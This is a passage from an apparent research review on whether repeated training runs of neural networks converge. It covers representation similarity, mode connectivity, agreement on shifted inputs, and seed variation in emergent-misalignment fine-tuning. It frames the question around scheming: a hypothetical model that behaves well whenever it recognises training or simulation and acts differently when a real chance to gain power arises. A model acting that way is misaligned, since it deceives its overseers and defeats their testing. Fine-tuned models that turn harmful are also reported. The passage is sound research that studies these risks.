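The first case resembles what Kornblith and colleagues found near the output of their CIFAR-10 networks. In a layer of 64 units, networks trained from two different seeds shared only about ten dimensions, mostly those with the largest variance. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the networks may have shared little more than what they needed to predict the labels. Any features not needed for that could lie in the other dimensions, where differences would barely affect CKA.

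Two networks can have perfectly matching representations and still use them differently. In the earlier example with two features that always agree in training, suppose two networks represent both features identically, but one network's output layer uses feature one and the other's uses feature two. Their CKA is 1 on any set of inputs, yet they give opposite answers on every mixed input. If the researcher measures CKA only on training inputs, two networks can score 1 even if they represent different features, because the two features never differ on those inputs.

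### Convergence with capability

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when their architecture, training objective and type of data differ. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more benchmark tasks had representations more similar to one another. Huh and colleagues also gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, and found that better language models organised the captions in a way more similar to how vision models organised the pictures.

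Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks' representations might converge. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that serve all of them. A small model may be unable to express the best solution, so different small models miss it in different ways, whereas large ones can all find it. Finally, larger models can fit the same data in more ways, but networks tend to learn simple fits, and Huh and colleagues hypothesise that this tendency gets stronger with size.

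The last suggestion answers the claim that scale widens the choice of solutions. On this view, more solutions fit the data as scale increases, but training still ends in a smaller part of that set. We can't tell from the measured trend whether this cause or one of the others is responsible. For example, models trained on more varied data could become more alike without any change in their preference for simplicity.

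The level of similarity was also low. Huh and colleagues list each input's nearest neighbours in both models and count how many appear on both lists. With ten neighbours, their highest score of 0.16 means about 1.6 of the ten matched. Chance would give about 0.01 for 1,024 unrelated inputs, so the similarity is real. They leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference.

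Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether the trend with size comes from the measures themselves. They identified two distortions. The first affects wide models. If two networks of width d produce unrelated random activity on n inputs, linear CKA is not zero but roughly

CKA by chance ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.2 at a width of 256, 0.5 at 1,024 and 0.89 at 8,192. Real activity varies mostly in a few directions, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still grows with width. The second distortion affects deep models, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have many more chances of a high score.

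To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture and recomputed the final score many times. They then calculated

calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

where τ is a threshold that about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. Anything below the threshold counts as zero. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each similarity measure tracked the language model's capability.

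| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes (how well one set of points can be rotated onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable models are therefore more alike in which inputs they represent as close neighbours. There is much less evidence that they are alike in how they arrange inputs overall, and Gröger and colleagues found that even the distances between neighbours did not match.

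The trend also depends on how similarity is measured. In models of astronomical images, Hoy, Lutterbach and Chong (2026), in *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, found that similarity increased with size more clearly after they fitted a linear map between the two representations than before. Factors other than size also affect similarity. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text model with 109 million weights that aligned better with vision models than language models 660 times its size did. Unlike those language models, it was not trained to predict the next token.

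None of these comparisons varies only the seed. Two runs of one language model share their data and architecture, so they should be much more alike than a language model and a vision model. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found much higher alignment between models of the same type than across types. The work on convergence is useful here mainly as a warning that a rise in raw CKA with model size is weak evidence of convergence unless the researchers have calibrated it.

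### Missing connections and different mechanisms

Huh and colleagues also cite linear connectivity as evidence that networks converge in their weights. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) provides the best support for linking connectivity to what networks have learned. It defines two models as mechanistically similar if the same kinds of change to an input leave the performance of both unharmed. For example, a new background should harm the performance of a network that recognises planes by the blue sky around them, but not one that recognises them by their shape.

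To create networks with known mechanisms, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position gave away the label. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, and networks trained on plain images ignored it. The researchers found a loss barrier on the straight line between the two kinds of network, even after reordering the units, but they easily found curved paths without one.

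One conjecture is that two trained networks use different mechanisms if they have no linear connection, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering neurons. It holds for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, and experiments with larger image classifiers support it.

In the most practical of these experiments, Lubana and colleagues trained a network on images of which 60 percent had the box, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without the box. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, which deliberately creates a barrier between the old weights and the new ones. Their method also penalises differences between the network's average representations of images with and without the box. The table gives accuracy in percent.

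| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning across a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Box in the position that matches the label | 98.4 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random position | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Box matches the label, but the picture is random | 83.4 | 8.8 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still relied on the box, although none of the fine-tuning images contained one. Its accuracy on images without a box did not reveal the problem. The shared starting point that makes fine-tuning runs agree can therefore pass a bad mechanism on to all of them. A high learning rate sometimes removed the reliance on the box, and in those cases a barrier appeared.

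The conjecture is harder to apply to two networks trained from scratch, because a remaining barrier may only mean that the search missed a better reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues could not connect image classifiers of ordinary width, even though the networks behaved similarly during training. They suggest that some symmetry other than reordering may also be involved.

### Why a connection does not imply the same mechanism

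If the conjecture is true, networks with the same mechanism must be connected, but connected networks can still have different mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues say explicitly that their claims allow connections between mechanistically different models, and point out that any weighted average of two solutions to a system of linear equations is also a solution.

The two-feature example shows how. Let a model's output be

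output = w₁ × (feature one) + w₂ × (feature two)

The two features are always equal in training, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. One run ends with the weights (1, 0) and relies only on feature one, while another ends with (0, 1) and relies only on feature two. Every blend of these weights also adds up to 1, so the training loss is zero all along the line between them and there is no barrier. But on the input where feature one is 1 and feature two is 0, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

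The barrier is zero because it depends only on the blends' loss on the inputs used to measure it, and these inputs are usually like the training data. Real networks are not linear in their weights, and Lubana and colleagues expect linear connections between different mechanisms mainly when the mechanisms are about equally complex. But two shortcuts could plausibly be about equally complex, as could two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training. Even within BERT's larger basin, models differed widely on the trick sentence pairs.

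### Two networks side by side

Ito and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from separate random weights and averaged each pair's weights directly, without matching up their units. At ordinary widths this works badly, because unit 7 in one network has no particular relation to unit 7 in the other. But the averaged network's accuracy rose steadily with width, and in very wide networks it nearly equalled that of the originals.

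The table gives the barriers at the half-and-half blend for the widest networks, averaged over three pairs. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. VGG-11 and ResNet-20 are standard image classifiers.

| Network and data | Width relative to normal | Accuracy lost without matching units (points) | Loss barrier without matching | Loss barrier after matching |
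|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, MNIST | 16 times (8,192 units) | 0.5 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Three hidden layers, Fashion-MNIST | 16 times (8,192 units) | 2.5 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 1.3 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 2.7 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

Matching the units first did not help in three of the four cases and on average made the barrier larger, though results varied a lot between pairs. Ito and colleagues also randomly shuffled the units of both networks before averaging the networks, and accuracy stayed high when the networks were sufficiently wide. If averaging worked because corresponding units had similar weights, shuffling should have sharply reduced accuracy.

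Their explanation is that the averaged network contains both originals. Let Wₐ and W_b be the weights of one layer in the two networks, and zₐ and z_b the activity that each network feeds into it. Suppose the activity reaching this layer in the averaged network is zₐ + z_b, apart from a scale factor. The layer then computes

½(Wₐ + W_b)(zₐ + z_b) = ½(Wₐzₐ + W_b z_b) + ½(Wₐz_b + W_b zₐ)

The first bracket on the right contains what the two networks would compute separately. The second contains the interference from one network's weights acting on the other's activity. Ito and colleagues found that this interference shrinks as width grows, because each network's activity lies mostly in directions that the other's weights map close to zero. The layer then passes on half the sum of the two separate results.

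The activation function then sets negative values to zero. The two results stay mostly separate through this step because few units are strongly active in both networks. In the second hidden layer of the wide MNIST network, about 95 percent of units receive almost no input, which leaves about 400 of the 8,192 in use. If each network's 400 units were chosen at random, two networks would share only about 20. At the normal width of 512 units, they would share more than 300 if each still used 400.

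After L layers, the output of the averaged network is

output = (½)^L × (output of network a + output of network b)

The averaged network therefore acts as an ensemble of the two models, adding their scores for each class. The factor (½)^L doesn't change which class scores highest, but it makes the network much less confident, which raises the loss. The loss barriers in the table are small only because Ito and colleagues first rescaled the outputs to correct for this.

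This gives a second explanation for why two networks can have almost no barrier between them. The networks may be nearly the same, so that every blend resembles both, or their weights may differ so much that they don't interfere and the average can contain both. Ito and colleagues show that these explanations are incompatible, since two networks with the same weights would interfere completely.

Greater width makes the second kind of connection easier, whatever the two networks compute. In the two-feature example, if a network that copies feature one and a network that copies feature two use separate hidden units, averaging their weights gives a network that outputs a quarter of the sum of the features. Doubling that output fits the training data perfectly, although the two original networks disagree on every mixed input. The barrier can therefore fall at large widths because there are more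 hidden units, even if the solutions agree no more than before.

Ito and colleagues' experiments do not establish that their pairs were different solutions. They measured the accuracy of averages, which would also be high if both networks computed almost the same function with different units, so the barrier cannot distinguish the two possibilities. The networks quite likely did compute almost the same function on familiar inputs, given how closely Vyas and colleagues' wide networks agreed on individual images.

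The effect also depends on how the networks were trained. With a much weaker penalty on large weights, the barriers between the averaged networks were large, because each network's activity was spread over more directions. Training with Sophia, an optimiser that uses curvature, gave better networks but larger barriers between them. All the tests used simple image datasets and networks many times the normal width, so it is unknown whether separately pretrained language models can share space in this way.

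Ito and colleagues' result changes how to read some of the earlier evidence on weights. A ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width has a low barrier even without matching, so a low barrier at that width is not evidence that matching found units that really correspond. Ainsworth and colleagues also saw barriers fall to zero as networks became wider, after matching their units. Their finding is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that wide networks reach the same solution apart from the order of their units.

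Connections between fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint are different, because the copies start from the same weights and usually stay close to them. Randomly reordering the units of one network tests whether its connection to the other depends on similar weights. If the barrier stays low, the connection does not depend on them. If the connection fails, the networks were close in weight space before the reordering, but this does not establish which feature each one uses, as the box experiment and the linear example illustrate.

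## Whether agreement holds on unfamiliar inputs

Two networks that rely on different features behave differently only on inputs where those features lead to different outputs. A schemer behaves well in training by definition, so it would agree with an honest model on everything that training tested. Agreement between runs on familiar inputs therefore doesn't show whether either run produced a schemer. The counting argument is about inputs unlike those in training, where runs may agree much less.

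### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the 100 copies of BERT that Juneja and colleagues later sorted into two clusters. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, every model scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On average, two models gave the same label 93.1 percent of the time.

The models differed far more on HANS, the set of trick sentence pairs. Their accuracy varied most, from 5 to 55 percent, in the category where the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. The table divides this category by grammatical construction.

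| Construction | Invented example of a false inference | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse thanked the pilot, so the pilot thanked the nurse | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Prepositional phrase | The nurse beside the pilot saw the cook, so the cook saw the pilot | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Relative clause | The nurse thanked the pilot who the cook saw, so the nurse thanked the cook | 9 | 67 | 33 |
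| Conjunction | The nurse saw the pilot and the cook, so the pilot saw the cook | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Passive | The nurse was thanked by the pilot, so the nurse thanked the pilot | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The best and worst models must have given different answers to at least 66 percent of the swapped-sentence pairs. All 100 models agreed on the passives, and nearly all their answers were wrong. Unfamiliar inputs therefore don't always make runs disagree. McCoy and colleagues think that runs differ where training favors several solutions equally, so that small chance differences determine which one each run reaches.

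Short training may explain some of the failures. These models made three passes through the data, and *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that training for more than ten passes significantly improved HANS accuracy in all its settings. But higher average accuracy does not necessarily mean that the runs agree more.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that stronger inductive biases in the model, or training data that cover more of the language, could make runs more consistent.

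### What broader data can cover

Broader training data help runs agree by making unfamiliar inputs familiar. In the example with two features that always match in training, four functions fit the data. If we add both mixed inputs and their labels, only one function fits, so every successful run must agree. Adding only one of them can make runs disagree more, as the earlier table showed, so agreement need not rise steadily as the data broaden.

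Developers usually train larger models on more data, which makes rare situations less likely to be missing. Suppose that a kind of situation occurs in one document in a million. The chance that n randomly chosen documents contain no example of it is about e^(−n/1,000,000):

| Documents | Chance that the situation is missing |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90 percent |
| 1 million | 37 percent |
| 10 million | 0.005 percent |

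One example rarely settles how a model behaves, so covering a situation usually takes more than one. Fehlauer and colleagues compared language model training runs and found that they agreed much more on common words than on rare ones. If a situation never occurs in the source, collecting more documents from it won't add that situation to the training data.

Models that behave alike on familiar inputs can still differ on unfamiliar ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random seed used for fine-tuning. Two of these models had nearly identical calibration (the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right) on the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type. Training on photographs from the fifth type would probably make their calibration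 on it more similar, but they could still differ on a sixth.

CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures from the web, is unusually accurate on altered versions of ImageNet. To test whether near copies of the test images explain this, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that were more similar to the test images than ImageNet's own training images are. Models trained on the rest lost little accuracy, so they must have learned features that carry over to less similar pictures. This is a reason to expect broad pretraining to help somewhat beyond its own data, but the experiment measured accuracy, not agreement between seeds.

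### Image models with and without broad pretraining

D'Amour and colleagues ran a more direct comparison. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet 50 times, starting from different random weights. They also fine-tuned a larger model, BiT, on ImageNet 30 times, each time from the same checkpoint pretrained on JFT-300M, a much bigger image collection. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings.

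| Test images | ResNet-50, from scratch | BiT, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The pretrained models' scores varied much less than the other group's on pixelated images, about as much on blurred images, and more on images with altered contrast, where their standard deviation was about twenty times as large as on ordinary images. ObjectNet scores varied little in either group, though somewhat more among the pretrained models.

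Models with similar scores can still give different answers, so D'Amour and colleagues also counted how often two models disagreed. On ObjectNet, models trained from scratch disagreed 50.9 percent of the time and pretrained models 25.3 percent. On ordinary images of the same kinds of object, the rates were 24.5 percent and 9.4 percent. The pretrained models therefore disagreed about half as often on the unfamiliar images and 62 percent less often on the familiar ones.

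Greater accuracy explains only part of the fall in disagreement. The error rate on ObjectNet fell by 35 percent, less than the disagreement did, so the pretrained models also shared more of their mistakes. D'Amour and colleagues speculate that as models grow, aspects of a model that training does not determine may account for more of the remaining room for improvement on unfamiliar inputs. The disagreement rates on ObjectNet are evidence against this, but the spread of scores on ObjectNet and on the contrast test gives it some support.

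This comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because BiT is also a larger network. All 30 BiT runs also start from the same checkpoint, so the figures don't measure how much results vary with the pretraining seed. In Yang and Park's 278 small transformers, accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities varied sevenfold with that seed.

Agreement on one stress test is also weak evidence of agreement on another. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models from five pretraining runs, and how well a model did on one language stress test mostly did not predict how well it did on a different one.

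### When familiar agreement predicts unfamiliar agreement

For many changes in the data, agreement on familiar inputs is quite informative. Earlier work had found that a model's accuracy on shifted data often follows closely from its accuracy on familiar data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found the same pattern in how often two models give the same answer:

Φ⁻¹(agreement on shifted data) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b

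Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent so that the points fall on a straight line. The slope a and the constant b depend on the shift and are nearly the same for agreement and accuracy.

For ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, a is 0.972 and b is −0.274. Two models that agree on 84 percent of ordinary ImageNet images should then agree on about 76 percent of the new ones, and two that agree on 99 percent should agree on about 98 percent. So if scale makes models agree on familiar images, it should also make them agree on images shifted in this way.

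Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts. The table shows the R² of a straight-line fit, where 1 is perfect.

| Shifted data | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife photographs from camera traps (iWildCam) | 0.738 | 0.424 |
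| Images of cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | 0.263 | 0.226 |

The last two rows are exceptions. On the tissue images, models with the same accuracy on familiar data had very different accuracy on the shifted data, and agreement was just as hard to predict.

On the probit scale, the pretrained models and the models trained from scratch varied about equally on the contrast test above, and the pretrained models varied about a quarter as much on pixelated images. Pretraining appeared to increase the spread in raw accuracy on the contrast test because the models trained from scratch got only 9 percent of those images right, which left their scores little room to vary.

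The HANS results do not fit this pattern. McCoy and colleagues' models had almost the same accuracy on familiar inputs, so a line with a slope near 1 would put their HANS scores within a few points of one another, but the scores were up to 50 points apart. A line fitted across good and bad networks can be accurate overall and still miss large differences between networks that do equally well on familiar inputs.

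*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) may explain such exceptions. It proves that, for a simple linear classifier, three conditions together can break the pattern: the model gives weight to irrelevant features, the shift changes those features in a direction that opposes the model's weights, and the model classifies many inputs by only a small margin. Training on noisy data can produce such a model. Fog obscures every useful feature, while HANS makes one particular cue, shared words, misleading for any model that relies on it. Runs that rely on this cue to different degrees would then get very different scores.

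### Fine-tuned models that fail together

Networks trained from scratch follow the line whether the runs differ in their starting weights or their data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that lightly fine-tuned models often do not follow it. The study fine-tuned CLIP and language models such as GPT-2 many times from the same pretrained weights, varying the starting values of the output head, the order of the data, or the choice of training examples.

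Only random heads reliably made agreement follow the same line as accuracy. When the runs differed only in their data, their predictions agreed almost as often on shifted inputs as on familiar ones, even though their accuracy fell. Hypothetically, accuracy might drop from 90 to 75 percent while agreement drops only from 98 to 97 percent, in which case most of the new mistakes would be the same in both runs.

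This is good evidence that a shared pretrained model can make fine-tuning runs behave similarly on unfamiliar inputs. In small transformers trained from scratch, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that data order affected behaviour on unfamiliar strings about as much as the starting weights did. Developers who fine-tune a language model to write text usually keep its existing output layer, so they avoid the randomness of initializing a new one.

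But the fine-tuning in the 2024 study used very small steps, and the language models in its main experiments had well under a billion weights. When the researchers combined language models pretrained on different text collections, agreement again fell along with accuracy. The runs therefore seem to have agreed because they started from the same checkpoint.

Separately developed models can share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong, and found that more accurate models did so more often. Rising agreement can therefore partly reflect shared errors.

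### Does the spread shrink with size?

Few experiments vary both model size and seed and then test unfamiliar inputs. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) comes close. They fine-tuned seven of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion weights, on 16 sentence pairs and tested them on HANS. They repeated this with ten different sets of examples.

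The smallest models did poorly on HANS. Compared with models of 125 million weights, average accuracy after training on RTE, another sentence-pair task, was 14 points higher at 13 billion weights and 9 points higher at 30 billion. Larger models did better on average, but results still varied widely between runs, as they did when small transformers added 40-digit numbers. Mosbach and colleagues also changed the training examples from run to run, so the spread in their results reflects both the examples and the seed.

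Larger models can be less consistent even on familiar inputs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. With the noise from the limited test set removed, the standard deviation of the error rate across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. The study attributes this to unstable fine-tuning.

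The evidence closest to the safety question comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models to write insecure code, using two seeds for each. The models then completed sentences unrelated to code. The table shows how much worse the completions were, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those of the same model trained on secure code. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

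| Model | Weights | One seed | Other seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | Not significant | Not significant |

Most of the smaller models showed the effect with neither seed, some models showed it with one, and two very large models showed it with both. This resembles the earlier pattern in which spread rises and then falls. If the pattern is real, scale made the runs agree on the bad outcome.

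Two seeds are too few to establish this, though. A model with an even chance of either outcome would give matching results half the time. Two similar runs can also fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold. One of the models whose seeds disagreed is as large as any in the table. The seed also affected timing: Qwen3-235B showed no significant effect at step 24 of 40 with one seed, but with the other seed the last safe checkpoint was at step 12.

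Another study found little variation in a model with 32 billion weights. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell between runs. They found no run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but behaved clearly better on unrelated questions, and the apparent differences shrank as they tested more answers. All the runs started from the same model, and a wider search might have found other solutions.

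*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. So even if every seed gives the same result on one dataset, training on a slightly different dataset may give a different result.

In other fine-tuning experiments, the seed changed the size of an effect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five copies for each combination of model and dataset, and fine-tuning made the model more harmful in every case. For a Llama model with one billion weights, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights for a language with little available text, and the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of the 1,000-question test. Neither result shows a trend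 with model size, but the second suggests that a large model can still vary considerably where it has little training data.

Comparisons between different models are even harder to interpret. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that two frontier models agreed more in their readings (0.164 on its scale) than two small ones did (0.041). The larger models were also newer, so size may not be the cause. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found that models gave very different distributions of answers to open-ended questions, even between sizes of the same model family. Neither study compared seeds.

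### Situations that no training data contain

The evidence that scale helps agreement hold is strongest when the unfamiliar inputs are altered or newly collected versions of a familiar task. Pretrained image models disagreed half as often on ObjectNet, and agreement on many such shifts rises with agreement on familiar data. But those image models differed in data and starting point as well as size, so broad data and a shared checkpoint may explain the lower disagreement more than size does.

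Larger models often follow the intended cue more reliably on tests that set one cue against another, like HANS, but these experiments don't show that their training runs become more alike. The only sign that broad misbehaviour after narrow training becomes more consistent at large sizes comes from two seeds per model.

A schemer's real opportunity to gain power is a different kind of unfamiliar input. Training can make stories and simulations of such opportunities familiar, and developers can penalise a model that takes the simulated ones. But by Carlsmith's definition, a schemer understands when it is in training, so it could behave well in every simulation it recognises and still act differently when the opportunity is real. More data of this kind would constrain it only if it mistook some of the simulations for real opportunities.

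## How far the evidence reaches frontier training

Studies that repeat pretraining have compared benchmark scores in models with up to 7 billion weights, and individual answers in models with up to about one billion. Frontier models are much larger and also go through kinds of training that most of these studies left out. The table lists the main differences and how each could affect agreement between runs.

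| Feature of frontier training | Why runs might agree more | Why runs might agree less |
|---|---|---|
| Greater size | Disagreement on ordinary text falls slowly as models grow | New solutions become possible |
| Different amount of data per weight | More data cover more rare situations | Very long pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable |
| One pretraining run per model | Every later version starts from the same weights | Another pretraining run might have given them all a different trait |
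| Several stages of later training | A stage can remove differences left by an earlier one | Each stage makes random choices of its own |
| Long reinforcement learning | Rewards can favour one solution in every run | The model's outputs become its training data, so small accidents can build up |

If disagreement on web text kept falling at the rates that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured, disagreement at a trillion weights would still be 25 to 35 percent of its level at one billion. This estimate extrapolates the trend over a thousandfold range, and it concerns average predictions, which common words dominate.

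The effect of data per weight is harder to guess, because the small models in these studies often had plenty of data for their size. The Pythia runs used 300 billion tokens, or about 730 per weight at the largest size and 21,000 at the smallest. The larger Pythia models agreed more despite having less data per weight. Kirk's convergence argument implies that more training per weight should make fine-tuning more consistent, but the OLMo-1B results suggest the opposite.

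The effect of several training stages depends on whether each one shrinks or enlarges the differences between runs. Three stages that each halved the differences would leave an eighth of them, while three that each enlarged them by half would make them more than three times as large. Most experiments with several seeds had only one stage after pretraining, so they can't show which happens over several stages.

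### Whether reinforcement learning stays near its starting point

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, which a program or another model scores. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that training on its own answers keeps a model close to where it started.

One study used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. As the models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated tests barely changed. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating answers from another source, reached similar scores on the new task but lost far more of their earlier abilities.

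The KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96 percent of the variation in a toy task with handwritten digits and 71 percent in the language models. In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues also ran supervised fine-tuning on the set of labels that solved the task with the smallest possible divergence, and the model then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on which solution training leads to, and reinforcement learning tends to lead to one close to the starting model.

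To see why, suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30 percent of the time, by method B 10 percent, and otherwise fails. All three final models below always succeed.

| Final model | Method A | Method B | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original ratio | 75% | 25% | 0.92 |
| Uses only A | 100% | 0% | 1.20 |
| Uses only B | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

If training only discards the failures and keeps the successes, it produces the first model, which has the smallest divergence of any perfect model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that standard reinforcement learning converges to this solution under certain conditions. One condition is that any mixture of two achievable models is also achievable, which need not hold for neural networks. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use method B would produce the third model.

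Theory from 2026 shows that the result of training depends heavily on the procedure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that without a penalty for divergence from the starting model, the objective contains only the expected reward. All three models in the table then score equally well, so any preference for the first must come from how training searches for a solution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning with such a penalty keeps old behaviour that supervised fine-tuning on new data alone loses. But the target in this analysis explicitly includes the old behaviour, so the result doesn't cover training without such a target.

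Training a model on its own outputs, with a version of the model acting as its teacher, also doesn't guarantee that it stays near its starting point. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows that this method, called self-distillation, can move a model further than the nearest solution with the same success rate. The extra distance equals the divergence between the self-distilled solution and the nearest one. In the example, a teacher that always preferred B would add 2.30 − 0.92 = 1.39, allowing for rounding.

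Even when the nearest solution is unique, separate runs may not all reach it, because real training uses limited batches of answers. If one batch happens to contain more successes by method B than usual, training makes B slightly more likely, and the reward does nothing to reverse the change. The share of each method can then drift until a run uses only one. If drift were the only influence, three-quarters of runs would end with A and a quarter with B, and two finished runs would use different methods 37.5 percent of the time. Two successful answers from the starting model differ in method equally often, so chance variation within one model would have become a lasting difference between models. A penalty for divergence would oppose this drift, and if A earned slightly more reward than B, every run would tend towards A.

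*RL's Razor* compares trained models only with their starting point, so it does not show how much they differ from one another. Shenfeld and colleagues also say that the link between divergence from the starting model and forgetting is untested at frontier scale.

The original result weakens when a model trains on a longer sequence of tasks. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model that reads images and text on five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy on the five tasks in percent.

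| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in *RL's Razor* | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with a penalty for divergence on the current task | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO, a newer reinforcement learning method | 70.1 | 55.9 |

Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but it caused a lot. Average scores on eleven outside benchmarks also fell, from 59.5 before training to 50.9 after training with GSPO, a reinforcement learning method. Luo and colleagues explain that a model can stay close to its old behaviour on the new task while drifting on earlier ones, so divergence on the new task predicts forgetting only when the tasks are similar. Training on all five tasks together would probably have reduced the forgetting.

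They also prove a limit on how much success on an old task can change. For rewards between 0 and 1,

change in success rate ≤ √(H × D / 2)

where H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. With D = 0.0001, the limit is 10 percentage points for answers of 200 tokens and 50 points for answers of 5,000. Frontier models often write long chains of reasoning, so a tiny average drift per token guarantees much less about them.

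If reinforcement learning stays close to its starting point, runs from the same checkpoint should remain similar, but runs from separately pretrained checkpoints would also keep much of the difference between those checkpoints.

### Other companies' models as a substitute for repeated runs

Several companies train frontier models for similar purposes, so agreement between their models is indirect evidence about what repeating a training run would produce.

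Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a measure called CAPA, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracy. If two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, they agree about 65 percent of the time. If they instead agree 80 percent of the time, their CAPA is about 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its top choice.

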